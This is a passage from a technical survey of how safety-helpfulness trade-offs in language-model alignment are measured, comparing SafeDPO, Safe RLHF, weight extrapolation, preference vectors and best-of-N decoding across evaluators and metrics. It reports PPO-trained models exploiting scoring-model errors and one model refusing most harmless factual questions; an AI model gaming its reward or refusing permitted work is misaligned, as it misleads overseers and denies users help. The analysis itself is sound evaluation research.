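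Wachi and colleagues compared P-SACPO with soups of two DPO models, one trained for each objective. P-SACPO with q = 0.75 dominates two of the three soups. But the most helpful soup, with win rates of 81.6% and 58.8%, dominates P-SACPO with q = 0.25. The two-stage version is clearly better only toward the safe end of the frontier.

In another experiment, soups did worse than choosing at random between the two models. *PEO* (Liu, 2025) trained Llama-1-7B with DPO for each objective and tested the models on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless prompts. The helpfulness model had an average reward of 6.31 and an average cost of −7.86, and the safety model had 3.93 and −12.43. The chosen soup had a reward of 4.11 at a cost of −9.55, where random choice would give a reward of 5.43. For Llama-3-8B, the soup's reward fell short by about 0.6. These gaps are consistent with averaging undoing part of each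 model's training, although a curve of raw reward can dip below the straight line between the two models for other reasons.

### Going beyond the trained models

If averaging shrinks the changes from training, enlarging them may help. PEO, short for post-training extrapolation optimization, does this. Let Δ_help and Δ_safe be the changes in weights from the SFT model to the helpfulness model and the safety model. PEO starts from a soup and adds more of both changes. In total, this gives

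θ = θ_ref + a · Δ_help + b · Δ_safe,

where a and b are the sums of the soup weights and the extrapolation weights. A soup has a + b = 1, while PEO can go well beyond that. Liu searched seven soup weights and six extrapolation weights for each objective, which allows up to 252 combinations, using 1,000 development prompts. The table gives the best settings and the results on Anthropic's prompts.

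| Base model | a (helpfulness) | b (safety) | Soup: reward / cost | PEO: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1-7B | 0.5 | 1.75 | 4.11 / −9.55 | 13.59 / −12.67 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5 | 1.75 | 4.22 / −8.70 | 14.58 / −11.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.75 | 8.19 / −7.92 | 10.34 / −11.45 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.5 | 2.0 | 7.99 / −6.50 | 13.06 / −11.41 |

PEO dominates the soup for all four base models on these prompts. On the Vicuna test set, the two Llama versions had higher reward than their soups but also slightly higher cost. In all four cases, the best starting soup was the safety model alone, so the gains came from extrapolation rather than interpolation.

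Liu attributes the improvement to escaping poor local solutions. A simpler explanation may be that the original DPO models had not moved far enough. Under the linear approximation, multiplying both changes by 2 is equivalent to halving β, and Liu's learning rate for DPO was 40 times lower than the one in SACPO. Longer training or a lower β might have produced much of the same gain, but Liu doesn't report that comparison or any measured KL. The improvement over soups may therefore come from using a larger KL budget.

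The size of the rewards is another reason for caution. For Llama-1-7B, PEO scores 13.59, more than twice the 6.31 of the model trained purely for helpfulness, even though PEO uses only half of that model's change. Liu names only one pair of scoring models, those released with Beaver-v1, so the same models were apparently used both to choose a and b and to grade the results. Testing on new prompts shows that the settings weren't specific to the development prompts, but not whether they score well because of errors in the scoring models.

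Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, use a similar formula with a different kind of change. For each objective, they train one DPO model on the normal preferences and another on the same preferences with the labels swapped. Subtracting the second model's weights from the first's gives a preference vector v, and the final model is

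θ = θ_ref + η_help · v_help + η_safe · v_safe.

Four DPO runs are enough for any choice of the two scales, and for Llama-3.1-8B they took four hours on eight H100 GPUs. Liang and colleagues tried −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 for each scale and report smooth changes in the intended directions. With both scales at 1, average reward was 2.00 and average harmlessness was 3.25. A soup of PPO-trained models scored 1.81 and 5.57, so neither dominates the other.

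Ideally, the swapped-label model would move in the opposite direction from the normal one, and subtracting its change from the normal change would double the step. In practice, the cosine similarity between the two directions was between −0.47 and −0.71 rather than −1. If both changes are equally long, the resulting vector is 1.7 to 1.9 times as long as the normal change alone.

This affects the paper's test of whether the swapped-label models are necessary. On Llama-3.1-8B, using only the normal changes gave a reward of 1.45 and harmlessness of 1.27, both worse than with the full vectors. But that baseline also used a much shorter step. To separate direction from distance, Liang and colleagues would have had to scale the normal changes up to the same length. PEO's preferred safety scale of 1.75 to 2 suggests that scaling them up could have closed part of the gap.

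Their experiment with PPO shows that a model can dominate another on both axes and still be bad. When they built the vectors from PPO-trained models instead, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.47 for helpfulness and 5.93 for harmlessness, both better than the DPO version. But it refused 69.8% of harmless factual questions from TruthfulQA, compared with 10.1% for the DPO version. A third of the helpfulness prompts came from TruthfulQA, yet the reward model still scored the PPO version higher on average.

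The PPO vectors also varied between runs. Across three random seeds, their helpfulness vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.26, compared with 0.999 for DPO. Curves built from different runs' PPO vectors may therefore differ even when the scales are identical.

### Choosing responses while decoding

The sweep that requires the least compute doesn't change the model's weights. In best-of-N sampling, the reference model writes N responses to a prompt, the scoring models rate them, and the user sees the response with the highest r − λc. Changing λ only requires selecting again from the responses already scored.

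In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) call their version LARA. They calculate λ from sampled responses, as MoCAN does, but use binary search instead of gradient descent. They prove a bound on the error in λ, with one term that shrinks with more prompts and another that shrinks with more responses per prompt.

Best-of-N sampling has a KL divergence from the reference model of at most log N, which is 2.8 for N = 16. A response can be selected only if it is among the N samples, so its probability is at most N times what it was under the reference model. This bound makes best-of-N a useful check on trained models. If a trained model has a KL above log N but a lower average of r − λc on the same scores, training has moved it further from the reference than that average required.

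LARA's calibration assumes the ideal policy for a chosen β, which best-of-N only approximates. In the three-response example with λ = 1, the ideal policy for β = 1 gives the careful answer 45% of the time, with an average cost of −0.23, while best-of-2 gives it 56% of the time, with an average cost of −0.28. Chittepu and colleagues describe the calibrated λ as the exact solution for sequence-level sampling, but this holds only if N and β match well enough. Their measurements on BeaverTails prompts suggest that N and β did match well enough, since values of λ below the calibrated one exceeded the cost limit and values above it met the limit but lost helpfulness unnecessarily.

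For Llama-3.2-3B, Chittepu and colleagues compared the calibrated value, λ = 0.6, with λ = 0 and λ = 2 on 1,024 test prompts, using the released Beaver scoring models. Responses were very harmful at λ = 0, while λ = 2 reduced helpfulness and added little safety. At λ = 0.6, best-of-N was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, but Safe RLHF had the best trade-off overall.

When GPT-4o-mini rated the responses, however, the best-of-N points barely moved as λ changed. Chittepu and colleagues argue that this judge merges helpfulness and harmlessness. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models. But its harmlessness ratings did rise with λ for another decoding method, CD-Q, so they can reflect such changes. The best-of-N curve may partly reflect preferences that LARA's scoring models share with the Beaver models, since both learned from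 closely related data.

CD-Q belongs to a family of methods that steer each token rather than choosing among finished responses. They pick the next token y_t using

log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) + w · (r − λc),

where y_<t is the response so far and w sets the strength of the steering. Here the scores must judge an unfinished response. Two other methods, ARGS and PARGS, do this poorly. ARGS applies a reward model that learned from complete responses, while PARGS assumes that every opening deserves the same preference label as its full response. CD-Q instead trains a network to predict the final score from the partial response. On the Beaver scores, all three were less helpful than the SFT model, though safer. Their points say more about the difficulty of scoring partial responses than about how much helpfulness the base model must give up to be safe.

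## What the two axes measure and who scores them

A model's position on the plot depends on the metric, the test prompts and the evaluator, as well as the model. Kim and colleagues report a case in which changing only the evaluator reverses the result. Safe RLHF scores far better than SafeDPO on both axes with one pair of scoring models, but worse on both with a second pair from the same research group.

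### Six common metrics

| Metric | What it reports | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | average score from a reward model | the zero point has no meaning |
| Mean cost | average score from a cost model | very safe responses offset unsafe ones |
| Harmless ratio | share of responses that the evaluator counts as safe | slight and severe harm count the same |
| Win rate | how often the evaluator prefers the model to a baseline | choice of baseline, handling of ties |
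| Elo | one rating per model, fitted to win rates within a group | choice of models in the group |
| Judge score | average grade from a general chat model, often out of 10 | wording of the instructions, little room at the top |

Mean cost can fall without the harmless ratio rising. Suppose model A answers four prompts at costs of −2, −2, 1 and 1, and model B answers them at −9, −9, 1 and 1. B's mean cost is −4 and A's is −0.5, but each model answers half the prompts safely. If one of B's safe answers became unsafe, at a cost of 1, B's mean cost would be −1.5, still lower than A's, although only a quarter of B's answers would be safe.

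Mean cost and the harmless ratio can also rank real models differently. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, Kim and colleagues found that P-SACPO had the safer mean cost, at −4.16 compared with −3.63 for Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF had the higher harmless ratio, with 88.97% of its responses safe compared with 85.46% for P-SACPO. Mean cost is the right metric for checking whether a method met an average-cost limit. The harmless ratio is closer to what matters to users, because making an already safe reply safer protects nobody. But it doesn't account for severity, so an insult and working instructions for a bomb each count as one unsafe response.

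Win rates depend heavily on how often the judge declares a tie. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 compare Safe RLHF with the SFT model under three sets of instructions, and Safe RLHF won 46%, 85% and 69% of the harmlessness comparisons. Under the first set, GPT-4 graded each response separately, and 47% of the comparisons were ties. Under the other two, it graded both responses together, and only 7% and 19% were ties. Without ties, the win rates are 86%, 91% and 85%, which are much closer together.

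Elo ratings turn the win rates among a group of models into one number per model. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison. Dai and colleagues set Alpaca-7B's rating to 1000 and found that Beaver-v3 was 245 points more helpful when GPT-4 judged and 364 points more helpful when people judged. Those leads correspond to expected win rates of about 80% and 89%. Elo is a curved function of the win rate, so choosing randomly between two models generally doesn't give a point on the straight line between their ratings.

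A model's score on a relative metric also depends on which other models it is compared with. In a test by Liang and colleagues, people ranked responses from four methods, and a response in second place counted as beating two of the other three. The four win rates therefore had to average 50%. Adding a fifth method that always came last would have raised all four rates, even though the original methods had not changed.

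Some papers build an axis from existing benchmarks instead. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024) introduces BFPO, an offline method that learns from helpfulness preferences and safety labels. The paper measures helpfulness with AlpacaEval 2.0 and harmlessness as the average score on two kinds of task. In generative tasks, the model responds to harmful prompts and a classifier counts the harmless responses. Discriminative tasks test whether the model recognizes bias, toxicity and unethical conduct.

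Averaging the generative and discriminative scores changes which model ranks as safest. Across the six models in the main comparison, generative scores ranged from 40% to 97%, but discriminative scores only from 56% to 59%. BFPO had the highest average, 77.16, followed by a DPO model trained only on safety data, at 76.66. On the generative tasks alone, which measure how often a model responds harmlessly, the safety-only model scored 96.91% and BFPO 95.24%. BFPO was also more helpful, so it dominates the safety-only model if the harmlessness axis shows the average, but neither model dominates if the axis shows only the generative score.

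### The scale of the helpfulness axis

A reward model's zero is arbitrary, so a rescaled axis depends on its anchors, the models that define its fixed points. In their main results, Kim and colleagues map the SFT model's raw reward of −1.48 to 0 and the helpfulness-trained DPO model's raw reward of 4.27 to 10, so one point on their scale equals 0.575 points of raw reward.

Rescaling doesn't change the order of the models, but it can make the differences between them look larger or smaller. SafeDPO's rescaled score is 4.61 and Safe RLHF's is 4.23, which corresponds to a difference of 0.22 in raw reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response with that much more reward has a 55% chance of being preferred. Readers can convert rescaled scores to raw reward only if they know the anchors' raw scores, which Kim and colleagues provide.

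The anchors are also trained models, so their training affects every other score. If a better DPO run had raised the upper anchor to a raw reward of 6, SafeDPO's score would have dropped from 4.61 to 3.54 without any change in SafeDPO.

Mean rewards from different prompt sets aren't comparable. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so their preferences don't determine how rewards on one prompt relate to rewards on another. The reward model may therefore add a different offset on each prompt, but these offsets cancel when two models are compared on the same prompts. Cost is less affected because the safety labels tie its zero to the boundary between safe and unsafe responses on every prompt.

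### The evaluator reversal

In an appendix to the SafeDPO paper, Kim and colleagues scored their models with the reward and cost models released with Beaver-v1. These closely resemble the models they had used to train Safe RLHF; the two reward models, for example, have nearly identical training data, architecture and hyperparameters. Safe RLHF scored 10 for helpfulness and 11.8 for mean harmlessness, while SafeDPO scored 1.3 and 7.7.

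Safe RLHF's score of 10 in the appendix is not comparable with scores in the main results because the two scales have different anchors. The appendix scale runs from 0 for the least helpful model to 10 for the most helpful, which was Safe RLHF. The table below converts the appendix scores to the main scale and compares them with scores from the "unified" evaluators, which Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds of Safe RLHF.

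| Model | Helpfulness: v1 / unified | Mean harmlessness: v1 / unified | Harmless ratio: v1 / unified |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0 / 0 | −1.0 / −0.8 | 45.3% / 45.5% |
| DPO for helpfulness | 10 / 10 | −3.5 / −2.2 | 36.0% / 37.6% |
| DPO for harmlessness | −0.4 / 0.5 | 4.0 / 3.1 | 73.0% / 75.7% |
| DPO, preferred response safe | 8.5 / 9.1 | −0.5 / −0.2 | 48.9% / 49.8% |
| Safe RLHF | 21.0 / 4.2 | 11.8 / 3.6 | 91.3% / 89.0% |
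| SafeDPO | 2.5 / 4.6 | 7.7 / 6.0 | 96.0% / 96.9% |

The fourth model learned only from helpfulness pairs in which the preferred response was safe.

On a common scale, the reversal is larger than the original numbers suggest. The v1 reward model scores Safe RLHF more than twice as far above SFT as it scores a model trained purely for helpfulness. The two anchors are fixed, but switching to the unified reward model lowers Safe RLHF by 16.8 points, raises SafeDPO by about two, and moves the other two DPO models by less than one.

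The difference in scale between the two cost models doesn't explain the drop in Safe RLHF's harmlessness. A straight line through the scores of the DPO models trained for helpfulness and for harmlessness gives a rough conversion between the scales. It predicts a unified score of 5.8 for SafeDPO, close to the measured 6.0. For Safe RLHF it predicts 8.8, but the measured score is 3.6.

Kim and colleagues attribute the reversal to over-optimization, and the pattern supports this explanation. PPO trains directly against the scoring models, so it also reinforces responses that score well only because of those models' errors. The offline methods did not use those scores in training, so they could not directly exploit the errors.

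High accuracy on test data doesn't protect an evaluator from this problem. In the first round, the cost model of Dai and colleagues gave 95.62% of test responses a score with the correct sign, and their reward model ordered 78.13% of pairs correctly. Both figures are higher than those of the unified models. But the test responses came from the language model before that round of training, so the figures don't cover the responses it later learned to produce through PPO.

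The harmless ratio barely changes between the two pairs of evaluators, and SafeDPO leads on it in both. So Safe RLHF doesn't dominate SafeDPO when the safety axis shows the harmless ratio, even with the evaluators most favorable to Safe RLHF. Over-optimization inflated the size of the cost scores much more than it changed their sign. An already safe response can keep gaining harmlessness points, but it counts only once in the ratio.

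### How independent are the unified evaluators?

The unified models are separate from the ones used in training, but they started from the same LLaMA-7B model as the v1 evaluators and were trained on labels made under the same annotation rules, including some from the first round. If annotators consistently favored long answers, for example, both pairs of evaluators would probably favor them too.

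The later data makes the unified models better suited to judging Safe RLHF. In each round, Dai and colleagues collected responses from the latest trained model, so the second and third rounds include people's judgements of text from PPO-trained models. Training the unified models on these judgements could correct errors in the first-round scores.

SafeDPO may also have an advantage. Liang and colleagues describe the unified models as trained on the training split of PKU-SafeRLHF, and SafeDPO was trained on the 30K release of the same dataset. If SafeDPO and the unified models were trained on some of the same comparisons, the unified models would tend to give higher scores for whatever SafeDPO learned from them, including annotators' mistakes. The unified scores are good evidence that Safe RLHF's large lead was an artifact, but weak evidence for a difference as small as 4.6 against 4.2.

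Evaluators from outside the family can disagree because they measure something else. Liang and colleagues scored the same models with the unified cost model, GPT-4o and Perspective API, a Google Jigsaw service that detects toxic language. These are their results for Llama-3.2-3B:

| Method | Harmlessness, cost model | Harmlessness, GPT-4o | Harmfulness, Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 5.04 | 7.48 | 0.065 |
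| Soup of PPO models | 4.76 | 8.65 | 0.058 |
| Preference vectors | 3.59 | 7.89 | 0.050 |
| DPO, safety first | −0.17 | 6.37 | 0.047 |
| BFPO | −1.58 | 5.66 | 0.053 |

Safe RLHF is the safest of the five according to the cost model and the most harmful according to Perspective. With Mistral-7B as the base model, though, Safe RLHF has the best Perspective score and the third-best score from the cost model.

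A plausible explanation is that Perspective reacts to hostile wording. Polite instructions for committing fraud may contain no hostile words, and a refusal may contain some if it names the hateful idea it rejects. The human rankings also agree more closely with the cost model and GPT-4o than with Perspective. People ranked BFPO clearly last for harmlessness, with a win rate of 34%, while the soup, Safe RLHF and preference vectors had win rates between 52% and 59%. Perspective may be useful for measuring tone, but it can't confirm or refute a cost model's score for dangerous information.

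### What counts as helpful

Kim and colleagues also asked five people to label responses to 100 test questions, two per question from each model. These raters called 86.8% of the SFT model's responses helpful, compared with about half for both SafeDPO and Safe RLHF, although the unified reward model and GPT-4 had both ranked the SFT model last for helpfulness.

Kim and colleagues attribute the reversal to a difference in definitions. They instructed raters to ignore morality and personal safety when judging helpfulness. In their example, a frustrated user asks how to abuse a pet without anyone noticing. One response suggests ways to avoid detection. The other recommends taking breaks, breathing exercises and talking to someone. Raters were to label the first response helpful but harmful, and the second harmless but unhelpful. Kim and colleagues report that in the SafeRLHF dataset, responses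 like the second are often labelled both safe and helpful, while those like the first are ranked as less helpful.

Such labels would conflict with the dataset's written rules, which also separate helpfulness from harm, but annotators may not have applied the rules as intended. Dai and colleagues learned in early consultations that crowdworkers could find this artificial separation hard to understand, so they wrote two guides with examples.

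However, the dataset can't consistently favor caring refusals. When Kim and colleagues trained a DPO model on the helpfulness preferences alone, the harmless ratio fell from 45.5% to 37.6%. It should have risen if annotators had usually preferred the caring response. The labels probably mix both ideas of helpfulness.

The yes-or-no format may also explain part of the reversal, because a barely adequate answer gets the same label as an excellent one. The SFT model could therefore give the largest share of helpful answers and still have lower average quality.

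Even two human evaluations can disagree. Dai and colleagues' raters found Beaver-v3 far more helpful than its starting model, Alpaca-7B, but Kim and colleagues' raters preferred the model without safety training. The models and prompts differed, so the raters' instructions may not explain all of the disagreement. Still, readers can't tell what helpfulness meant just from knowing that humans rated it.

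If only compliance counts as help, some of the conflict between the two axes comes from that definition. A model can score well on both if caring refusals count too. Compliance is a reasonable thing to measure, but calling it "helpfulness" on dangerous prompts overstates what is lost by making a model safer, because a developer who never wanted the model to comply loses nothing of value when it refuses.

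### Safety inside a judge's helpfulness scores

General chat models used as judges tend to count a caring refusal as helpful, even when asked to grade only helpfulness. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 grade helpfulness out of 10, it gave 4.32 to the DPO model trained for helpfulness and 6.69 to the one trained for harmlessness. The unified reward model had scored the same two models 10 and 0.5 on its own scale.

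Across all eight models in that comparison, GPT-4's average grades for helpfulness and harmlessness have a correlation of 0.99, while the averages from the unified reward and cost models have a correlation of −0.41. SafeDPO has the highest GPT-4 grade on both axes, so it is the only model on that frontier. A reader of the GPT-4 plot would conclude that these methods involve no trade-off.

GPT-4 can grade a safe response as more helpful than one that gives the user what they asked for. On a test question about the best scams for taking people's money, the helpfulness-trained DPO model described eight scams in some detail and received helpfulness grades of 1, 2 and 1 under the three sets of instructions. SafeDPO suggested legal ways to earn money and received 8, 9 and 10.

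The wording of the scoring instructions can affect a score as much as the response does. For another question, about how to insult a "frenemy" without the person noticing, the DPO model's direct answer scored 4, 7 and 2 for helpfulness, depending on the instructions. SafeDPO's answer, which advised being assertive instead, scored 8 every time.

The helpfulness and harmlessness scores overlap partly because of the judge's instructions. The helpfulness prompt that Kim and colleagues adapted from Safe RLHF lists nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and politeness, but has no instruction to ignore harm. The matching harmlessness prompt rewards helpful information, so each score partly reflects the other quality.

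A high correlation alone doesn't prove that the judge is biased, since safer models might also write better answers. Kim and colleagues tested this with the newer GPT-5.1 by limiting the helpfulness comparison to pairs in which both responses were safe. SafeDPO won 84.5% of all comparisons with the helpfulness-trained DPO model, but only 62.1% of the safe pairs. Against Safe RLHF, which gives far fewer unsafe responses, its win rate fell less, from 65.9% to 59.7%.

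The drop from 84.5% to 62.1% suggests that much of SafeDPO's lead in helpfulness came from the other model's unsafe responses. But the filter also changed the mix of prompts. The unified cost model rated both models' responses safe on only 300 of 798 prompts, and these were probably the less provocative ones. The 62.1% is therefore a better estimate of relative helpfulness on those prompts than on the full test set. Even on those prompts, the judge might prefer the more cautious of two safe responses.

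GPT-4o-mini's ratings in the LARA experiments overlapped in a similar way. A practical remedy is to grade helpfulness on harmless requests, where a judge has little reason to reward refusal. If the evaluation requires dangerous prompts, evaluators should tell the judge whether a safe redirection counts as help, and use a sample of human labels to check that it follows the instructions.

### What a plot must state

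The plot's caption should give the source and number of prompts and say whether both axes use the same ones. Dai and colleagues built their test set from 14 categories of harm, public datasets and a tenth of their adversarial prompts. Liang and colleagues used separate sets of 900 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness. A test set of mostly dangerous requests can't reveal over-refusal, so Kim and colleagues needed a separate benchmark to measure it.

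Readers need to know the exact version of each scoring model, the data it was trained on, and any overlap with the data or scoring models used to train the plotted models. When a chat model or human raters do the scoring, readers need the full instructions and an account of how ties were handled. At least one evaluator should have had no part in training any of the models on the plot.

Readers need the names and raw scores of the anchors to interpret a normalized axis, and the cutoff for counting a response as harmless to interpret a harmless ratio. That cutoff was a cost of zero or less for Kim and colleagues' cost model and a grade above five for GPT-4.

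A caption for their main comparison could meet these requirements in a few lines:

Each model gives one response to each of 798 test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. Helpfulness is the mean score from beaver-7b-unified-reward, rescaled so that the SFT model (raw score −1.48) is at 0 and the model trained with DPO for helpfulness (raw score 4.27) is at 10. Harmlessness is the negative of the mean score from beaver-7b-unified-cost, where a cost of zero or less counts as safe. Both evaluators were trained on the three rounds of Safe RLHF data, which may overlap with the plotted models' training data.

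## Comparing curves and single checkpoints

Many papers compare methods using one checkpoint each, which can show only whether one model dominates the other. If model A is safer and model B is more helpful, the comparison doesn't show which method is better, because adjusting how strict either method is might produce a model just like the other.

Dominance at one pair of settings is useful to someone choosing between the two models, but it doesn't rank the methods. Kim and colleagues provide an example in the appendix to the SafeDPO paper, where they add SafeDPO's margin Δ to ordinary DPO. One version, here called helpfulness DPO, learns from all the helpfulness preferences. Another, filtered DPO, learns only from pairs in which the preferred response is safe. These are three ways to compare them, with each model's helpfulness and harmless ratio:

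| Helpfulness DPO | Filtered DPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Δ = 0: 10.00, 38.6% | Δ = 0: 9.04, 50.5% | neither dominates |
| Δ = 10: 9.18, 51.63% | Δ = 0: 9.04, 50.5% | helpfulness DPO dominates |
| Δ = 10: 9.18, 51.63% | Δ = 10: 8.82, 62.13% | neither dominates |

With larger margins, filtered DPO reaches harmless ratios that helpfulness DPO doesn't reach at any of the four margins tested. A reader who saw only the second row might miss this and conclude that filtering is useless.

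### A frontier from the SafeDPO appendix

The appendix covers three versions of DPO, each with Δ = 0, 2, 5 and 10. The third version, harmlessness DPO, learns from the harmlessness preferences. With SafeDPO at Δ = 10, that makes 13 models, all starting from the same SFT model and scored by the unified evaluators. Seven of them are on the measured frontier:

| Model | Δ | Helpfulness | Harmless ratio |
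|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness DPO | 0 | 10.00 | 38.6% |
| Helpfulness DPO | 2 | 9.98 | 43.75% |
| Helpfulness DPO | 5 | 9.60 | 49.5% |
| Helpfulness DPO | 10 | 9.18 | 51.63% |
| Filtered DPO | 5 | 8.90 | 60.5% |
| Filtered DPO | 10 | 8.82 | 62.13% |
| SafeDPO | 10 | 4.86 | 97.24% |

The choice of safety metric slightly changes which models are on the frontier. If mean harmlessness is used, filtered DPO with Δ = 0 is also on the frontier, because its mean of −0.19 is just above the −0.31 of helpfulness DPO with Δ = 10.

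The frontier has no points between harmless ratios of 62% and 97%, the range where a developer might most want to see the trade-off. If we drew a smooth line through the seven points, no data would support its shape in that range. Choosing between the models on either side of the gap with equal probability for each prompt would give an average helpfulness of 6.84 and a harmless ratio of 79.7%, so a new model in the gap should at least beat that.

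Filtered DPO and SafeDPO differ only on pairs in which annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. Filtered DPO drops these pairs, while SafeDPO swaps their labels. At Δ = 10, swapping the labels instead of dropping the pairs raises the harmless ratio by 35 points and lowers helpfulness by 4. Training on the filtered data plus a quarter, a half or three quarters of the swapped pairs might therefore produce models that fill the gap between the two.

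Raising Δ doesn't fill the gap, although in theory it should make helpfulness DPO much safer. With the margin, the loss for one pair is

−log σ(m − (h_l − h_w)Δ),

where m is the same quantity as in SafeDPO's loss, and h is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. With unlimited data, the best policy is proportional to π_ref · exp((r − Δh)/β). In ordinary DPO, unlike in SafeDPO, Δ therefore acts like λ with a cost of 1 for every unsafe response. With Δ = 10 and β = 0.1, an unsafe response should be about e^100 times less likely than an equally rewarded safe one that had the same probability under the reference model. In the experiment, nearly half of the responses were still unsafe.

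This is probably because the dataset records only one helpfulness preference per pair. If annotators preferred the unsafe response, the margin adds 10 to the argument of σ, so the loss is almost zero and the pair has little effect on training. The ideal solution relies on other annotators sometimes choosing the safe response from the same pair, but the dataset doesn't include those judgements.

### Models behind the frontier

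At least one of SafeDPO and helpfulness DPO dominates each model in the next table. Kim and colleagues trained the MoCAN and PeCAN models themselves, using the methods' public code.

| Model | Setting | Helpfulness | Harmless ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness DPO | Δ = 0 | 1.04 | 76.82% |
| Harmlessness DPO | Δ = 2 | 1.62 | 86.25% |
| Harmlessness DPO | Δ = 5 | 3.11 | 90.13% |
| Harmlessness DPO | Δ = 10 | 3.43 | 93.88% |
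| PeCAN | λ = 3.2 | 0.61 | 90.63% |
| PeCAN | λ = 1.0 | 0.85 | 87.88% |
| PeCAN | λ = 0.15 | 5.35 | 48.38% |
| MoCAN | λ = 2.0 | 5.97 | 49.75% |
| MoCAN | λ = 0.9 | 6.02 | 45.13% |
| MoCAN | λ = 0.5 | 6.51 | 40.13% |
| MoCAN | λ = 0.1 | 5.97 | 40.5% |

Harmlessness DPO improves on both axes each time Δ rises, so the model with Δ = 10 dominates the other three and the sweep is not a frontier. A line through the four points would slope the opposite way from a trade-off curve. A plausible explanation is that the models with smaller margins stopped well short of what the method can reach.

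At matched levels of safety, MoCAN and PeCAN are less helpful than the DPO models, but they also started from a different model. MoCAN with λ = 2.0 is 3.6 points less helpful than helpfulness DPO with Δ = 5, at almost the same harmless ratio. PeCAN with λ = 3.2 is 2.5 points less helpful than harmlessness DPO with Δ = 5. MoCAN and PeCAN started from Alpaca-7B, while the other models started from a version of Alpaca that had already had supervised fine-tuning on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. The gaps could therefore come from the methods, the extra fine-tuning, or both.

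The starting model can matter a great deal. When Kim and colleagues applied SafeDPO to a 13B model with the same hyperparameters, it scored 7.60 for helpfulness, 2.7 points above the 7B version, and was about as safe, with a harmless ratio of 97.00%. Because the 13B model is also larger, this gain isn't an estimate of how much helpfulness MoCAN and PeCAN lost because of their starting model.

The MoCAN rerun's results also differ from those of the original experiment. Huang and colleagues found that raising λ from 0.1 to 2 improved mean harmlessness by about 6.4 points, compared with only 1.4 points in the rerun. Part of the difference comes from the evaluators, because Huang and colleagues used the v1 cost model and the rerun used the unified one. The previous section's rough conversion between the two scales turns 6.4 points into about 4.5, which is still much larger than 1.4. MoCAN may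 have learned the v1 cost model's errors, since that model helped label its training data, or the rerun may not have reproduced the original training. Scoring the rerun's models with the v1 evaluators would help distinguish these explanations.

### Hypervolume

When curves cross or contain different numbers of points, researchers often reduce each one to its hypervolume. On a plot with two axes, this is the area that the points dominate, measured from a reference point in the lower left. To calculate it, sort the frontier points from most to least safe, so that helpfulness h₁, h₂, … rises while safety s₁, s₂, … falls. Then

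hypervolume = Σ (h_i − h_{i−1}) · (s_i − s_ref),

where s_ref is the reference point's safety and h₀ is its helpfulness. For the helpfulness DPO sweep and a reference point of (0, 0), the sum is 9.18 × 51.63 + 0.42 × 49.5 + 0.38 × 43.75 + 0.02 × 38.6, or about 512. SafeDPO has one point, so its hypervolume is a single rectangle, 4.86 × 97.24, or about 473.

The reference point can decide which method wins:

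| Reference point | Helpfulness DPO sweep | SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 512 | 473 |
| (0, 38) | 132 | 288 |

With a reference helpfulness of 0, SafeDPO leads whenever the reference harmless ratio is above about 8%. Neither 0% nor 38% is a neutral reference ratio, because measuring from 0% gives credit for safety levels that every model exceeds, and measuring from 38% gives the least safe models almost no credit. A developer who needs at least 90% of responses to be safe could measure from 90%, in which case the helpfulness DPO sweep would score zero.

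Some papers let the results determine the reference point. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) takes the worst score on each axis across all the compared methods and subtracts 10% of the range. This places every model inside the measured area, but it also means that adding a third method can reverse the order of the first two. If we apply this rule to helpfulness DPO and SafeDPO alone, helpfulness DPO has the larger area, 103 to 33. If we add the three PeCAN models, SafeDPO has the larger area, 335 to 191. None of the PeCAN models is on the frontier, but their low helpfulness moves the reference point to the left, and SafeDPO gains more area from this shift because it is safer.

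If one curve lies outside another along its whole length, the choice of reference point can't change which one ranks higher. This is the case in Lee and colleagues' main comparison of harmlessness and helpfulness, where the curve for their method, MAESTRO, is the outermost on BeaverTails. MAESTRO trains a single model that takes the desired weights from its prompt ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful").

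Hypervolume also favors methods with more runs, because adding a point can increase the area but never reduce it. The four helpfulness DPO models have individual hypervolumes of 386, 437, 475 and 474, measured from (0, 0). The best is nearly the same as SafeDPO's 473, so the sweep's lead of 39 over SafeDPO comes from combining the four runs.

Extra runs can raise hypervolume even if they add only noise. Suppose a researcher trains the same model twice. Its true scores are 5 for helpfulness and 90% for safety, and the measured scores are (5.2, 89%) and (4.8, 91%). These average to the true scores, but the two points together have a hypervolume of 472, compared with 450 for the true point.

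Hypervolume can rank two single checkpoints even when neither dominates the other. *APEX* (2026), a paper on text-to-image models, computes it by multiplying each model's improvements over the base model on four objectives. The proposed method scores 4.49, while training with fixed equal weights scores 0.41. The proposed method still doesn't dominate the fixed-weight model, which renders text more accurately (0.88 compared with 0.83). A model trained only for text accuracy reaches 0.92 on that objective, but its hypervolume is zero because it does slightly worse than the base model on two others.

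A hypervolume is hard to interpret without its reference point. In *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) steer a frozen Alpaca-7B toward helpfulness and harmlessness, using eight weightings of the two. They report a hypervolume of 261.26 for their method, CAGE, and between 102.64 and 114.05 for the three baselines. In the main text they describe this as an improvement of more than 200%, but the increase is between 129% and 155%. These percentages also depend on the reference point, which they don't give in the main text. CAGE's plotted curve encloses a larger area than the others, so the direction of the result is easier to trust than its size.

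### Noise in the frontier

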